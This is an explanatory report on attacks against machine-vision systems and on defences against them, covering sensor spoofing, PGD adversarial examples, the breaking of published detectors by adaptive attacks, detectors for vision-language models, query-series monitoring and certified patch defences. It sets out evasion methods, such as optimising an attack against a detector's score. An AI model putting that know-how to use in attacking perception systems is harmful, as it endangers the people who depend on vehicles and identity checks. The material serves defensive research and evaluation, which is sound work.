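# Detecting falsified sensor data in machine vision, and whether confidence should depend on where an input came from

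## How false data can reach a machine vision system

Machine vision is the automatic interpretation of images and other sensor readings by computer. Cars use it to find pedestrians and lane markings, banks use it to compare a customer's face with an identity document, and drones use it to hold their position. Each of these applications relies on a perception system, which is software, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". A statement can be wrong because the network made a mistake or because someone deliberately falsified the data. Defences against such falsification are now a research field in their own right.

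A defender can examine the content of the data for signs of manipulation, or trace which device produced the data and what happened to it on the way. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) describes the same division in newsrooms, between tools that help journalists verify material and technology that guarantees the authenticity of material from trusted sources. It is harder to decide whether a machine that can do both should have the same confidence in two identical images when one comes from a verified camera and the other from an unknown source.

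### One image, from the street to the brakes

When a car's forward camera views a pedestrian twenty metres ahead, sunlight reflected off the pedestrian passes through the lens to a sensor chip, which converts it into a grid of numbers. Electronics in the camera correct colour and brightness, a data link carries the numbers to the car's computer, and software rescales the image to the size the detection network accepts. The network outputs a list of detections. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, represents each camera detection as a box around the object, a class label and a confidence score. Planning software uses the list to choose a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error at the camera can affect how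 the car steers and brakes.

Later processing often filters out false data before it affects a vehicle's behavior. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) drew on 121 papers to trace sensor errors through whole vehicles, and they stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm. Tracking software compares successive frames and may discard a false obstacle that appears in only one, and the system may reject a false camera detection that another sensor contradicts. Later modules can also make an error worse. Prediction software may extend the path of a false vehicle at medium range into an expected collision, which makes the planner brake hard unnecessarily.

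### Four places where falsehood enters

An attacker can alter the scene in front of the camera, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or holding a mask up to a phone. The sensor measures the light correctly, but the scene has been falsified. Showing a false object to a genuine camera is a presentation attack. If the alteration is designed to make a model err, researchers call the result an adversarial example. People often barely notice such alterations. *Analysis of Sensor Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles* (Jakobsen, Knudsen and Andersen, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which stickers made to look like graffiti caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

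Physical interference with a sensor corrupts its measurements without changing the scene. Strong light can blind a camera, so that objects disappear from the image. False light pulses can make a LiDAR, a laser range sensor, record points where there is no object. Spoofing means making a real sensor report something that is absent or miss something that is present. Jakobsen and colleagues observe that a vehicle can easily detect that its LiDAR is blinded but cannot prevent it, whereas spoofed points are much harder to detect.

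A third method is to edit or replace the data after capture, either on the link from the sensor or in the software that passes frames to the neural network. For example, the camera may face an empty chair while the network receives a prepared video. In remote identity checks, this is called an injection attack.

Finally, false data can arrive in reports from other machines. Cars can exchange detections by radio to cover each other's blind spots, and some researchers have proposed that a car compare its own readings with its neighbours' as a defence against spoofing. Jakobsen and colleagues object that a neighbour can share incorrect data or serve as the attacker's tool. Each report also depends on the sending car's own chain of scene, sensor, link and software, so a car with a spoofed camera will send a false report even if its owner is honest and its radio link is sound.

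These entry points overlap a little. Light that someone shines from the roadside, for example, could count as part of the scene or as interference with the sensor. The classification matters less to a defender than which parts of the chain stayed genuine, because a check can only detect false data that enters at or before the part it examines.

### What a confidence score measures

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores between 0 and 1:

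$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road" are 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, 64.7, to give scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest, 0.84, is the confidence score. The scores always sum to one over the classes the designers chose, which do not usually include "this image is a fake". Softmax measures how far one class's logit is ahead of the others. Doubling all three logits therefore raises the pedestrian's score to 0.98 without changing the ranking.

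That sensitivity to scale has an awkward consequence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is linear in pieces. If one takes an input $x$ and multiplies it by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, the network eventually stays within one piece, where the logits are $V(\alpha x) + a$ with a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. The gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is then

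$$\alpha\,(V_k - V_j)\,x + (a_k - a_j),$$

which for almost any $x$ grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows. The top score therefore tends to 1 on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. The theorem does not carry over directly to images, whose pixel values have a floor and a ceiling, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also found a partial remedy: training the network to give even scores on noise images lowered its confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs.

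High confidence in deliberately falsified input is usually easier to explain. An attacker optimises an adversarial example to raise the logit of the desired class, so a high score is the intended result. If the attacker instead replaces the camera feed with video of a real pedestrian, the video contains the patterns on which the designers trained the network. A score of 0.97 is then accurate for the pixels, but the braking decision depends on what is in the road.

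Confidence scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outputs are right. In the standard example, from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues' *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, one groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a network gets 80 of 100 predictions right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

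Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar data. Guo and colleagues had found the networks of their day overconfident, and people still repeat that result as if it held for all networks. One of the newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence scores were too low, which gave it a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single fitted number, cut the error to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images, the same kind of correction made calibration worse. At the most severe level of corruption, the calibration error of a model named EVA was 0.034 higher with the correction than without it.

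Those corruptions were artificial but not hostile, and an attacker can do worse with little effort. If a well-calibrated detector has made 1,000 detections at 0.9 confidence, of which 900 were right, and an attacker adds 200 false objects that also score 0.9, only 900 of 1,200 detections are right, or 75%. Nothing inside the network has changed. A network is calibrated for a particular stream of inputs, and that calibration no longer holds when someone else controls part of the stream. The simplest case for letting confidence depend on origin is one where all 200 false objects came over one data link, because a machine that kept track of links could keep using 0.9 for the others.

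### Genuine footage of something false

Claims about origin often mix several properties, and data can have some without the others. Authenticity means that the data came from the stated device. Integrity means that nobody changed it afterwards. A digital signature supports both. The device uses a secret key to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the data has changed since it was signed, the check fails. Provenance is broader and covers where the data came from and what has been done to it since capture, including legitimate steps such as cropping. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed histories to media files, and its explainer includes in provenance who created a piece of content, and how, when and where.

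A complete and correct record of where data came from doesn't establish that what the data shows is true. If a signing camera films a television playing a fabricated clip of a burning building, the recording comes from the stated camera and may never be altered, but no building is on fire. The security paper *Scoop* (2025) treats this as a recapture attack on provenance systems. A staged scene can mislead in the same way, and Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* calls a signed photograph of one "cryptographically authentic and substantively false". C2PA (2025) acknowledges in its own white paper that its credentials show whether provenance information is well-formed and free from tampering, but not whether it is "true".

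A signed recording of a television showing a burning building establishes that the camera received that light at that time, but the signature is not evidence that a building is burning. An unsigned picture from an anonymous source may still be accurate, so a failed origin check removes a reason to believe the picture without proving it false.

Origin checks are most useful for detecting data that someone replaces after it leaves the sensor, provided the original was signed before the replacement. Data from a doctored scene or a spoofed sensor passes all of these checks. When a report comes from another machine, a signature identifies the sender but does not verify the sender's own sensors.

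### LiDAR and sensor fusion

A LiDAR sends out pulses of infrared light and times their echoes. An echo from an object 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. The distance and the direction of the pulse together give a point with three coordinates. The points from one sweep form a point cloud, in which a neural network looks for the shapes of cars and people and draws a 3D box with a confidence score around each. LiDAR measures depth far better than a camera, but a camera captures the colour and texture that help to tell one kind of object from another. LiDAR is vulnerable to false data because the sensor has to accept light from outside as its own echo.

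Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors or machines into one estimate of the scene. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network processes either. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector. Software then projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the image and treats the two detections as one object if the boxes overlap by more than a set fraction. A false object that appears to only one sensor may have no match, but Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target the matching rule itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, adds that redundant components may share software, calibration or a power supply. Agreement between two sensors is weaker evidence when the same fault or attack can affect both.

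### How researchers test a defence

A test result means little without a statement of what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An adaptive attack, which NIST classes as white-box, is designed with knowledge of the defence it must get past. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do because a defence that works only until someone studies it may fail soon after release.

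The two most important measures of a detector of false input are its detection rate, the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine inputs it flags by mistake. Even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. A car camera takes at least 30 frames a second, so a rate of 1% per frame means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If an attack lasts one second in that hour and the detector flags every frame of it, fewer than 3% of the alarms are real.

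Most detectors output a suspicion score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (the share of attacked inputs flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine inputs flagged). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose three attacked images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attacked image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since the AUC also counts thresholds with false-alarm rates that no operator would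 accept, the detection rate at a low fixed false-alarm rate is often more informative.

A detector can refuse to answer when it finds an altered image, but a robust classifier must still name the right class. At a bank, a refusal does little harm because the customer can try again. A moving car that rejects a frame still has to do something, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that for some machines even an immediate stop is dangerous.

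In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting small alterations to an image is mostly not much easier than classifying the altered image correctly. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels a clean image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version altered by up to $\epsilon$. One can then build a classifier that withstands alterations up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within distance $\epsilon/2$ for an image that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the clean original lies within that distance, and the label is right because any image it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original. The search would take far too long in practice, but the construction can be used to check whether a detector's claimed results are plausible.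 Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. Later evaluations broke many of these detectors completely.

The proof covers limited alterations of a genuine image and detectors that receive only the image. It may not apply to a wholly replaced video, which need not be close to any genuine original. The theorem also does not limit detectors that use a signature or a second sensor, because these add information from outside the image.

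## Detectors that examine only the image

A detector that examines only the image needs neither a special camera nor a record of where the data came from, so an operator can add it to almost any perception system. It depends on traces that an attack leaves in the pixels or in the network's response to them. Researchers have found many such traces since 2016, but attackers can remove most of them if they try.

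### How a small change misleads a classifier

To train a classifier, engineers adjust its weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low score. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels so as to increase the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, write one step of it as

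$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^k + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^k}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x^k), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^k$ the altered image after $k$ steps, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true class and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla$ shows whether increasing each colour value in the image would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount $\delta$. The projection $\Pi$ then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original.

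A common limit is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight of the 256 levels that a colour value can take, which people rarely notice. The attack works because it spreads the change over so many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose that moving one value by one level shifts the gap between two logits by only 0.00001. Moving all of them eight levels in the harmful direction shifts the gap by about 12, and the gap between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" in the earlier softmax example was only 2. Real networks are not linear, so PGD recomputes the gradient after every step. (Printed patches, which change one small area as much as the attacker likes, call for different defences.)

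If a detector computes a suspicion score from the same pixels the classifier uses, an attacker who knows the formula can add that score to the loss and search for a change that misleads the classifier while keeping the score low. This weakness has shaped most of the history of these detectors.

### What detectors measure

The simplest detectors flag images that the classifier labels with unusually low confidence. This catches careless attacks, but an attacker can keep altering the image until the wrong class has a high score.

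Other detectors use the network's internal activations, the numbers its intermediate layers compute. Designers train a second, smaller network to distinguish the activations of altered images from those of clean ones.

A related family measures distance from known clean data. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the detector compares this with the embeddings of clean images. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the $k$ closest ones. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for the directions in which clean data normally varies:

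$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

where $z$ is the new embedding, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean ones. If clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a displacement of 5 scores 0.5 along the first and 5 along the second. Some researchers use the same distances as evidence of how far to trust an output.

Transformation tests run the image through the network again after a slight blur, a small shift or a reduction in the number of colours. The network normally still classifies a genuine photograph of a ship as a ship, but its answer changes if the transformation disrupts a finely tuned alteration, as it may. Operators of online services can also look for the long series of nearly identical queries that an attacker needs if he cannot see inside the model.

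### Ten detectors, then thirteen defences

Early detectors performed well against attackers who did not know about them. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) reported in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* that a simple second network could separate altered from clean images with over 99% accuracy. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reported AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93 in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* for a detector that used the density of clean data around an image and the classifier's uncertainty about it.

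In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers, including these, and defeated them all by writing loss functions that covered the detector as well as the classifier. Some of the traces that detectors relied on were peculiar to the test data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one method worked largely because attacks had altered the border pixels, which are black in almost every genuine digit. The hardest detector to defeat ran the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how much the answers varied. Defeating it required larger changes to the images. Carlini and Wagner advised later researchers to test against an attacker with full knowledge, to publish false-alarm rates beside detection rates, and to use harder images than digits.

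Many researchers followed this advice, at least in form. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried to test adaptive attacks, and got past all thirteen. One detector accepted an image as genuine only if random noise left its class unchanged and a deliberate attack could easily change it. An altered image far from the boundary of the wrong class would pass the first test but was expected to fail the second. Tramèr and colleagues found altered images that passed both. They designed a separate attack for each defence, aimed at the component it relied on most, and these attacks were often simpler than those in the original evaluation.

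In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) repeated the exercise on a smaller scale. They set each detector to reject about 5% of clean images, then optimised attacks against that detector's score, within the limit of 8/255. Each test used 1,000 altered images that had fooled the classifier. The table gives the share of these images that each detector let through on three collections: CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and STL-10 (somewhat larger photographs).

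| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy (a score from all the logits) | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Internal activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.006 (guessing gives 0.5), so it almost always scored attacked images as more normal than genuine photographs.

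Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network, the verifier, which accepts the classifier's label only if it also gives that label enough probability. Its training included attacks aimed at the verifier itself. With that training, it let through 54% of attacks on CIFAR-10; without it, almost 100%. The improvement therefore came from the attack training, not from detecting a trace that attacks inevitably leave.

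Even this training covered only one kind of change, in which each colour value could move by at most 8/255. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried an attack with a cap of 3.0 on the overall change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The verifier let through about 95% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but only 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain part of the difference. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an overall change of 1.74, so a cap of 3.0 is looser than the training limit. The same calculation for an STL-10 image at its original size gives 5.2, so the cap of 3.0 is tighter.

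### What a reliable detector would imply

Tramèr's proof, introduced above, gives a reason to expect such failures, because it turns a robust detector into a classifier that withstands attacks half as large. Suppose a classifier and its detector together accept and correctly label 95 of 100 clean photographs, and never accept a wrong label for any version of those 95 altered by up to eight levels. The proof then yields a classifier that correctly labels at least 95% of the photographs under any attack of up to four levels. A claim to have built an impressive detector therefore implies a claim to have built a similarly impressive robust classifier, and years of research on robust classification have produced much more modest results.

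To label an image, the new classifier may have to search every image within four levels of it, which is impractical. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could take nine settings, from four levels down to four levels up, which makes about $10^{2931}$ candidates, and Tramèr offers no faster method. He also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust to $\epsilon$, again by an impractical search. With unlimited computing, robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, up to a factor of two in the size of the attack.

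The proof ignores limits on computing power, however, so a fast detector could exist where no fast classifier does, though nobody has shown that one exists. The proof also doesn't count against modest detectors. A detector that stops fewer than half of all attacks implies a classifier of modest robustness, and such classifiers exist. A detector may also be useful against attackers who cannot study it. But the proof gives no reason to believe near-perfect results from a detector that its designers never seriously attacked.

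### Detectors for vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. CLIP, the best-known example, places images and sentences in a shared embedding space. It classifies a photograph by finding which of several sentences, such as "a photo of a ship", is closest to it. Other models pass the image to a language model that describes it or answers questions about it. Small pixel changes mislead both kinds of model. Three detectors from 2026 illustrate how researchers now try to detect these changes.

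*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that uses sparse autoencoders inserted into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an openly available model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary here holds 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time. The designers picked the 256 features whose activity rose most in attacked images. SAEgis counts how many of these an image activates and flags the image if the count exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set using only clean images, so that 2% of them exceed it.

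The tests used two collections of everyday photographs and one of medical images, with 100 clean and 100 attacked images in each. When the calibration and test images came from the same collection, a version that combined three layers detected 97% of attacked images on average. Its detection rate fell by about one percentage point when the designers selected features with an older attack and tested on two newer, stronger ones. In the same test on one collection, the detection rate of a version that used a single late layer fell from 95% to 35%.

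A change of subject matter affected the false-alarm rate more than the detection rate. In one test, the designers calibrated SAEgis on medical images and ran it on everyday photographs. It caught all 100 attacked images, but only 81.9% of its alarms were correct, so it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean images, against a target of two. The designers had set the threshold using 100 clean images, so two or three unusual ones determined it. All the attacks in these tests were aimed at the model and none at SAEgis, so the results have the same weakness as those from 2017.

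*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied distance scores to two versions of CLIP and two similar models. Against ordinary attacks with a limit of 8/255, the nearest-neighbour score on one version of CLIP reached an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, it reached 0.997, and a threshold that caught 95% of attacks gave false alarms on 1.6% of clean images. But for ALBEF, a model that merges image and text in a further network, an attack on the merged representation cut the score's AUC on ImageNet to 0.52.

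Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the method with a theorem that an attacked image lies, on average, farther from a random clean image than its unaltered original does. The proof assumes that the attacker tries to push the attacked embeddings as far as possible from the distribution of clean ones. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who tries to avoid a distance detector by keeping the attacked embeddings close to clean ones.

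Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' own adaptive test shows the difference. The attacker knew the model and the score but computed distances against a different batch of clean images from the detector's. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the AUC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from nearly 1.00 to between 0.60 and 0.68 for the two versions of CLIP, and to about 0.5 for the other two models. On COCO, a similar collection, it ended between 0.68 and 0.74. A second score, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 on COCO but ranged from 0.32 to 0.92 on Flickr30k. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the detector robust under this attack, which is hard to accept when an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack was also moderate in strength, since it used one fixed balance between fooling the model and avoiding detection.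 They report that GeoDetect remained robust to a stronger attack that alternated between the two goals, but because they also call the results above robust, that description alone doesn't show how well it performed.

The third detector, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), uses a vision-language model to compare each image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and other broad subjects. It condenses the 70 similarity scores into 43 numbers. Some of these measure whether related phrases get similar scores, and others measure how much the scores change when the image is slightly moved or blurred. A small network then uses the 43 numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 93% of PGD attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The same design, trained only on PGD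 and tested on four other attacks across three image collections, had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.998. Each image takes four passes through the vision-language model, which limited the detector to about 34 images a second on a data-centre processor, only slightly more than one car camera produces.

When the attack also took the detector into account, the mean AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. The paper gives detailed settings for its ordinary attacks but not for these, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. In *Learning to Verify*, by the same two researchers, a direct attack reduced the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 to an AUC of 0.006, while the same kind of score kept 0.69 in the response-profile test. The underlying models differ, which may explain some of the gap, but a weaker attack in the response-profile test would also produce one.

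### Watching for series of similar queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still learn from its answers. The attacker submits an image, alters it slightly, sees how the answer changes, and repeats this, often tens of thousands of times. An online service can store its recent queries and look for such a series. The series contains information that no single image does, so Tramèr's proof does not apply.

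Blacklight, an established system of this kind, stores short codes computed from pieces of each query and raises an alarm when a new query shares too many codes with an old one. It can therefore raise false alarms when harmless queries resemble each other. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested it on 100 series of successive stills from fixed cameras, and at its recommended settings it flagged 96 to 100 of them.

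Lee and colleagues add a second stage. After a randomised comparison has grouped similar queries, they use a statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, to check whether the model's scores within the group depend on earlier scores. Scores in an attack should show this dependence, because the attacker chooses each query based on previous answers. The new system flagged none of the camera series and all of the attack series. In a larger mixture of queries, it found all attack queries on CIFAR-10, usually within 20 queries, and nearly all on ImageNet, usually within 45. Blacklight found 97% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. For this experiment, Lee and colleagues define the false-alarm figure as the share of flagged queries that were innocent, not the share of innocent queries that were flagged. The new system's figure averaged zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, and its worst value for a single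 attack was 0.09. Blacklight's averaged 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on ImageNet.

The adaptive test used an attack that first probes the system to learn how much random noise will hide the similarity between queries. The attack produced no successful adversarial example within 50,000 queries. But the test covered only 20 images from each collection, and zero successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 14%. The test also addressed only the first stage, and no attacker tried to disguise the dependence between scores.

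The statistical test in the second stage could also flag ordinary camera motion as an attack, because a pedestrian's score may rise steadily from frame to frame as a car approaches. Query monitoring protects only the service that receives the queries. An attacker who has a copy of the model, or a similar model, can prepare the altered image in private and submit it once.

### False alarms at video speed

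The target false-alarm rate for SAEgis is 2% of clean images. For a camera that takes 10 frames a second, or 600 a minute, that means about 12 false alarms a minute. The rate reached 22% after the change from medical images to everyday photographs, which would mean 132 false alarms a minute.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by much less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent. With independent errors, the chance of three together would be $0.02^3$, or eight in a million, and a false alarm would occur about once in three and a half hours. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If a false alarm in one frame gives the next a 90% chance of another, the chance of three in a row is $0.02 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 1.6%, and a minute of video contains almost ten such runs, bunched together wherever the scene is unusual. The rule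 also delays detection. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during the two extra frames, and the rule misses any attack that lasts only two frames.

A weak detector could do the reverse and raise an alarm if any of five frames looks suspicious. The trained verifier caught about 43% of attacks on CIFAR-10. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would catch at least one of five attacked frames 94% of the time. But at 5% false alarms per frame, it would also raise an alarm on 23% of clean groups of five.

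Combining frames helps against random errors. It does not help when engineers have set the detector's threshold on the wrong kind of scene, because the detector then errs on frame after frame. It also does little against an attacker who has learned to get past the detector, since a method that works on one frame will usually work on the next.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples. The article sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or standard attack, so a provider could cite a detector like those above without having tested it against an adaptive attacker. Whether that would be "appropriate" is left to technical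 standards and regulators.

These duties are not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing those rules. The list of high-risk biometric uses also excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a bank's face check.

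## Printed patches and defences with a proof

An adversarial patch is a pattern that fills one limited area of an image and makes a model err. The attacks in the previous section changed each colour value by at most a few levels. With a patch, the attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged but can use any colours inside that area. This makes patches practical in the physical world, because the attacker can print the pattern and stick it on a road sign.

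As with any altered scene, the camera is genuine, so an origin check cannot detect the patch. A system that has more confidence in verified cameras will also have more confidence in their images of the patched sign. The defence therefore has to use the content of the image. Since the attacker controls only one small area, the defender can try to cover it. Researchers have used this idea to build certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch within a stated limit can change the output on a given image.

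### Two rounds of masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe the attacked image as

$$x' = r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot z$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $r$ is a grid with zeros where the patch is and ones elsewhere, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $z$ is whatever the attacker wants to show. The attacker can put the patch anywhere and knows both the classifier and the defence.

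PatchCleanser runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the image, each with a blank square, or mask, over a different part. The defender does not know where the patch is, but arranges the masks so that at least one hides it completely. It is hard to tell which answer came from that mask.

Take an image of six by six cells and a patch of two by two. The masks are three cells wide and start at row 1, 3 or 4 and at column 1, 3 or 4, which makes nine masks. Any two-by-two patch fits inside at least one of them. Suppose the image shows a stop sign, and a sticker in rows 2–3 and columns 2–3 makes the classifier answer "speed limit". The first round might give these answers:

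| Mask position | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | stop | speed limit | speed limit |
| Rows 3–5 | yield | speed limit | speed limit |
| Rows 4–6 | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |

Only the top-left mask hides the whole sticker. The mask below it hides half, which in this example produces a third answer. A majority vote would return "speed limit".

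In the second round, PatchCleanser takes each minority answer, keeps its mask and adds each of the nine masks in turn. It accepts the answer only if all nine results agree with it. The top-left mask hides the sticker, so all nine results should be "stop", and PatchCleanser returns that label. The mask that gave "yield" leaves half the sticker visible. Adding the top-left mask hides the rest and changes the result to "stop", so PatchCleanser discards "yield". If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer. On an unaltered image, the first-round answers usually all agree, so PatchCleanser skips the second round.

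### Why no patch can change the answer

The proof has one main condition, which a defender can check on an unaltered photograph with a known label $y$. The classifier $F$ must give the right label under every pair of masks from the set $\mathcal{M}$:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

The pairs include each mask with itself, so the classifier must also be right under each mask on its own. Xiang and colleagues show that PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label if the condition holds, by ruling out the only three ways it could do so.

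The first-round answers cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and the classifier correctly labels the original photograph under a single mask. A wrong minority answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch. This leaves the original photograph under two masks, so at least one result is the right label and the results are not unanimous. Finally, PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority. If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would give the right label as a minority answer. Every second mask would then give the right label too, so PatchCleanser would have returned it before reaching the fallback.

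The argument does not depend on what the patch looks like. Adaptive attacks, which defeated most of the detectors in the previous section, therefore cannot succeed on a certified image if the patch stays within the assumed limits.

One of those limits is the size of the patch. If each mask is $m$ pixels wide and the next starts $s$ pixels further on, at least one mask is certain to cover the whole of any patch up to $m - s + 1$ pixels wide. In the small grid this gives $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$ cells. For photographs 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32, PatchCleanser's formula for 36 masks gives masks 64 pixels wide, starting 33 pixels apart. A patch 40 pixels wide is smaller than these masks but could still lie partly outside every one of them.

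### Accuracy and computing cost

Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test photographs that meet the condition. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Their best version labelled 83.9% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without a defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier certified defence in their comparison. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 89.1% for a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

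The difference between PatchCleanser's two ImageNet figures, about 22 percentage points, is the share of photographs that it labels correctly without an attack but has no guarantee for. Some of these may still withstand every patch. Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

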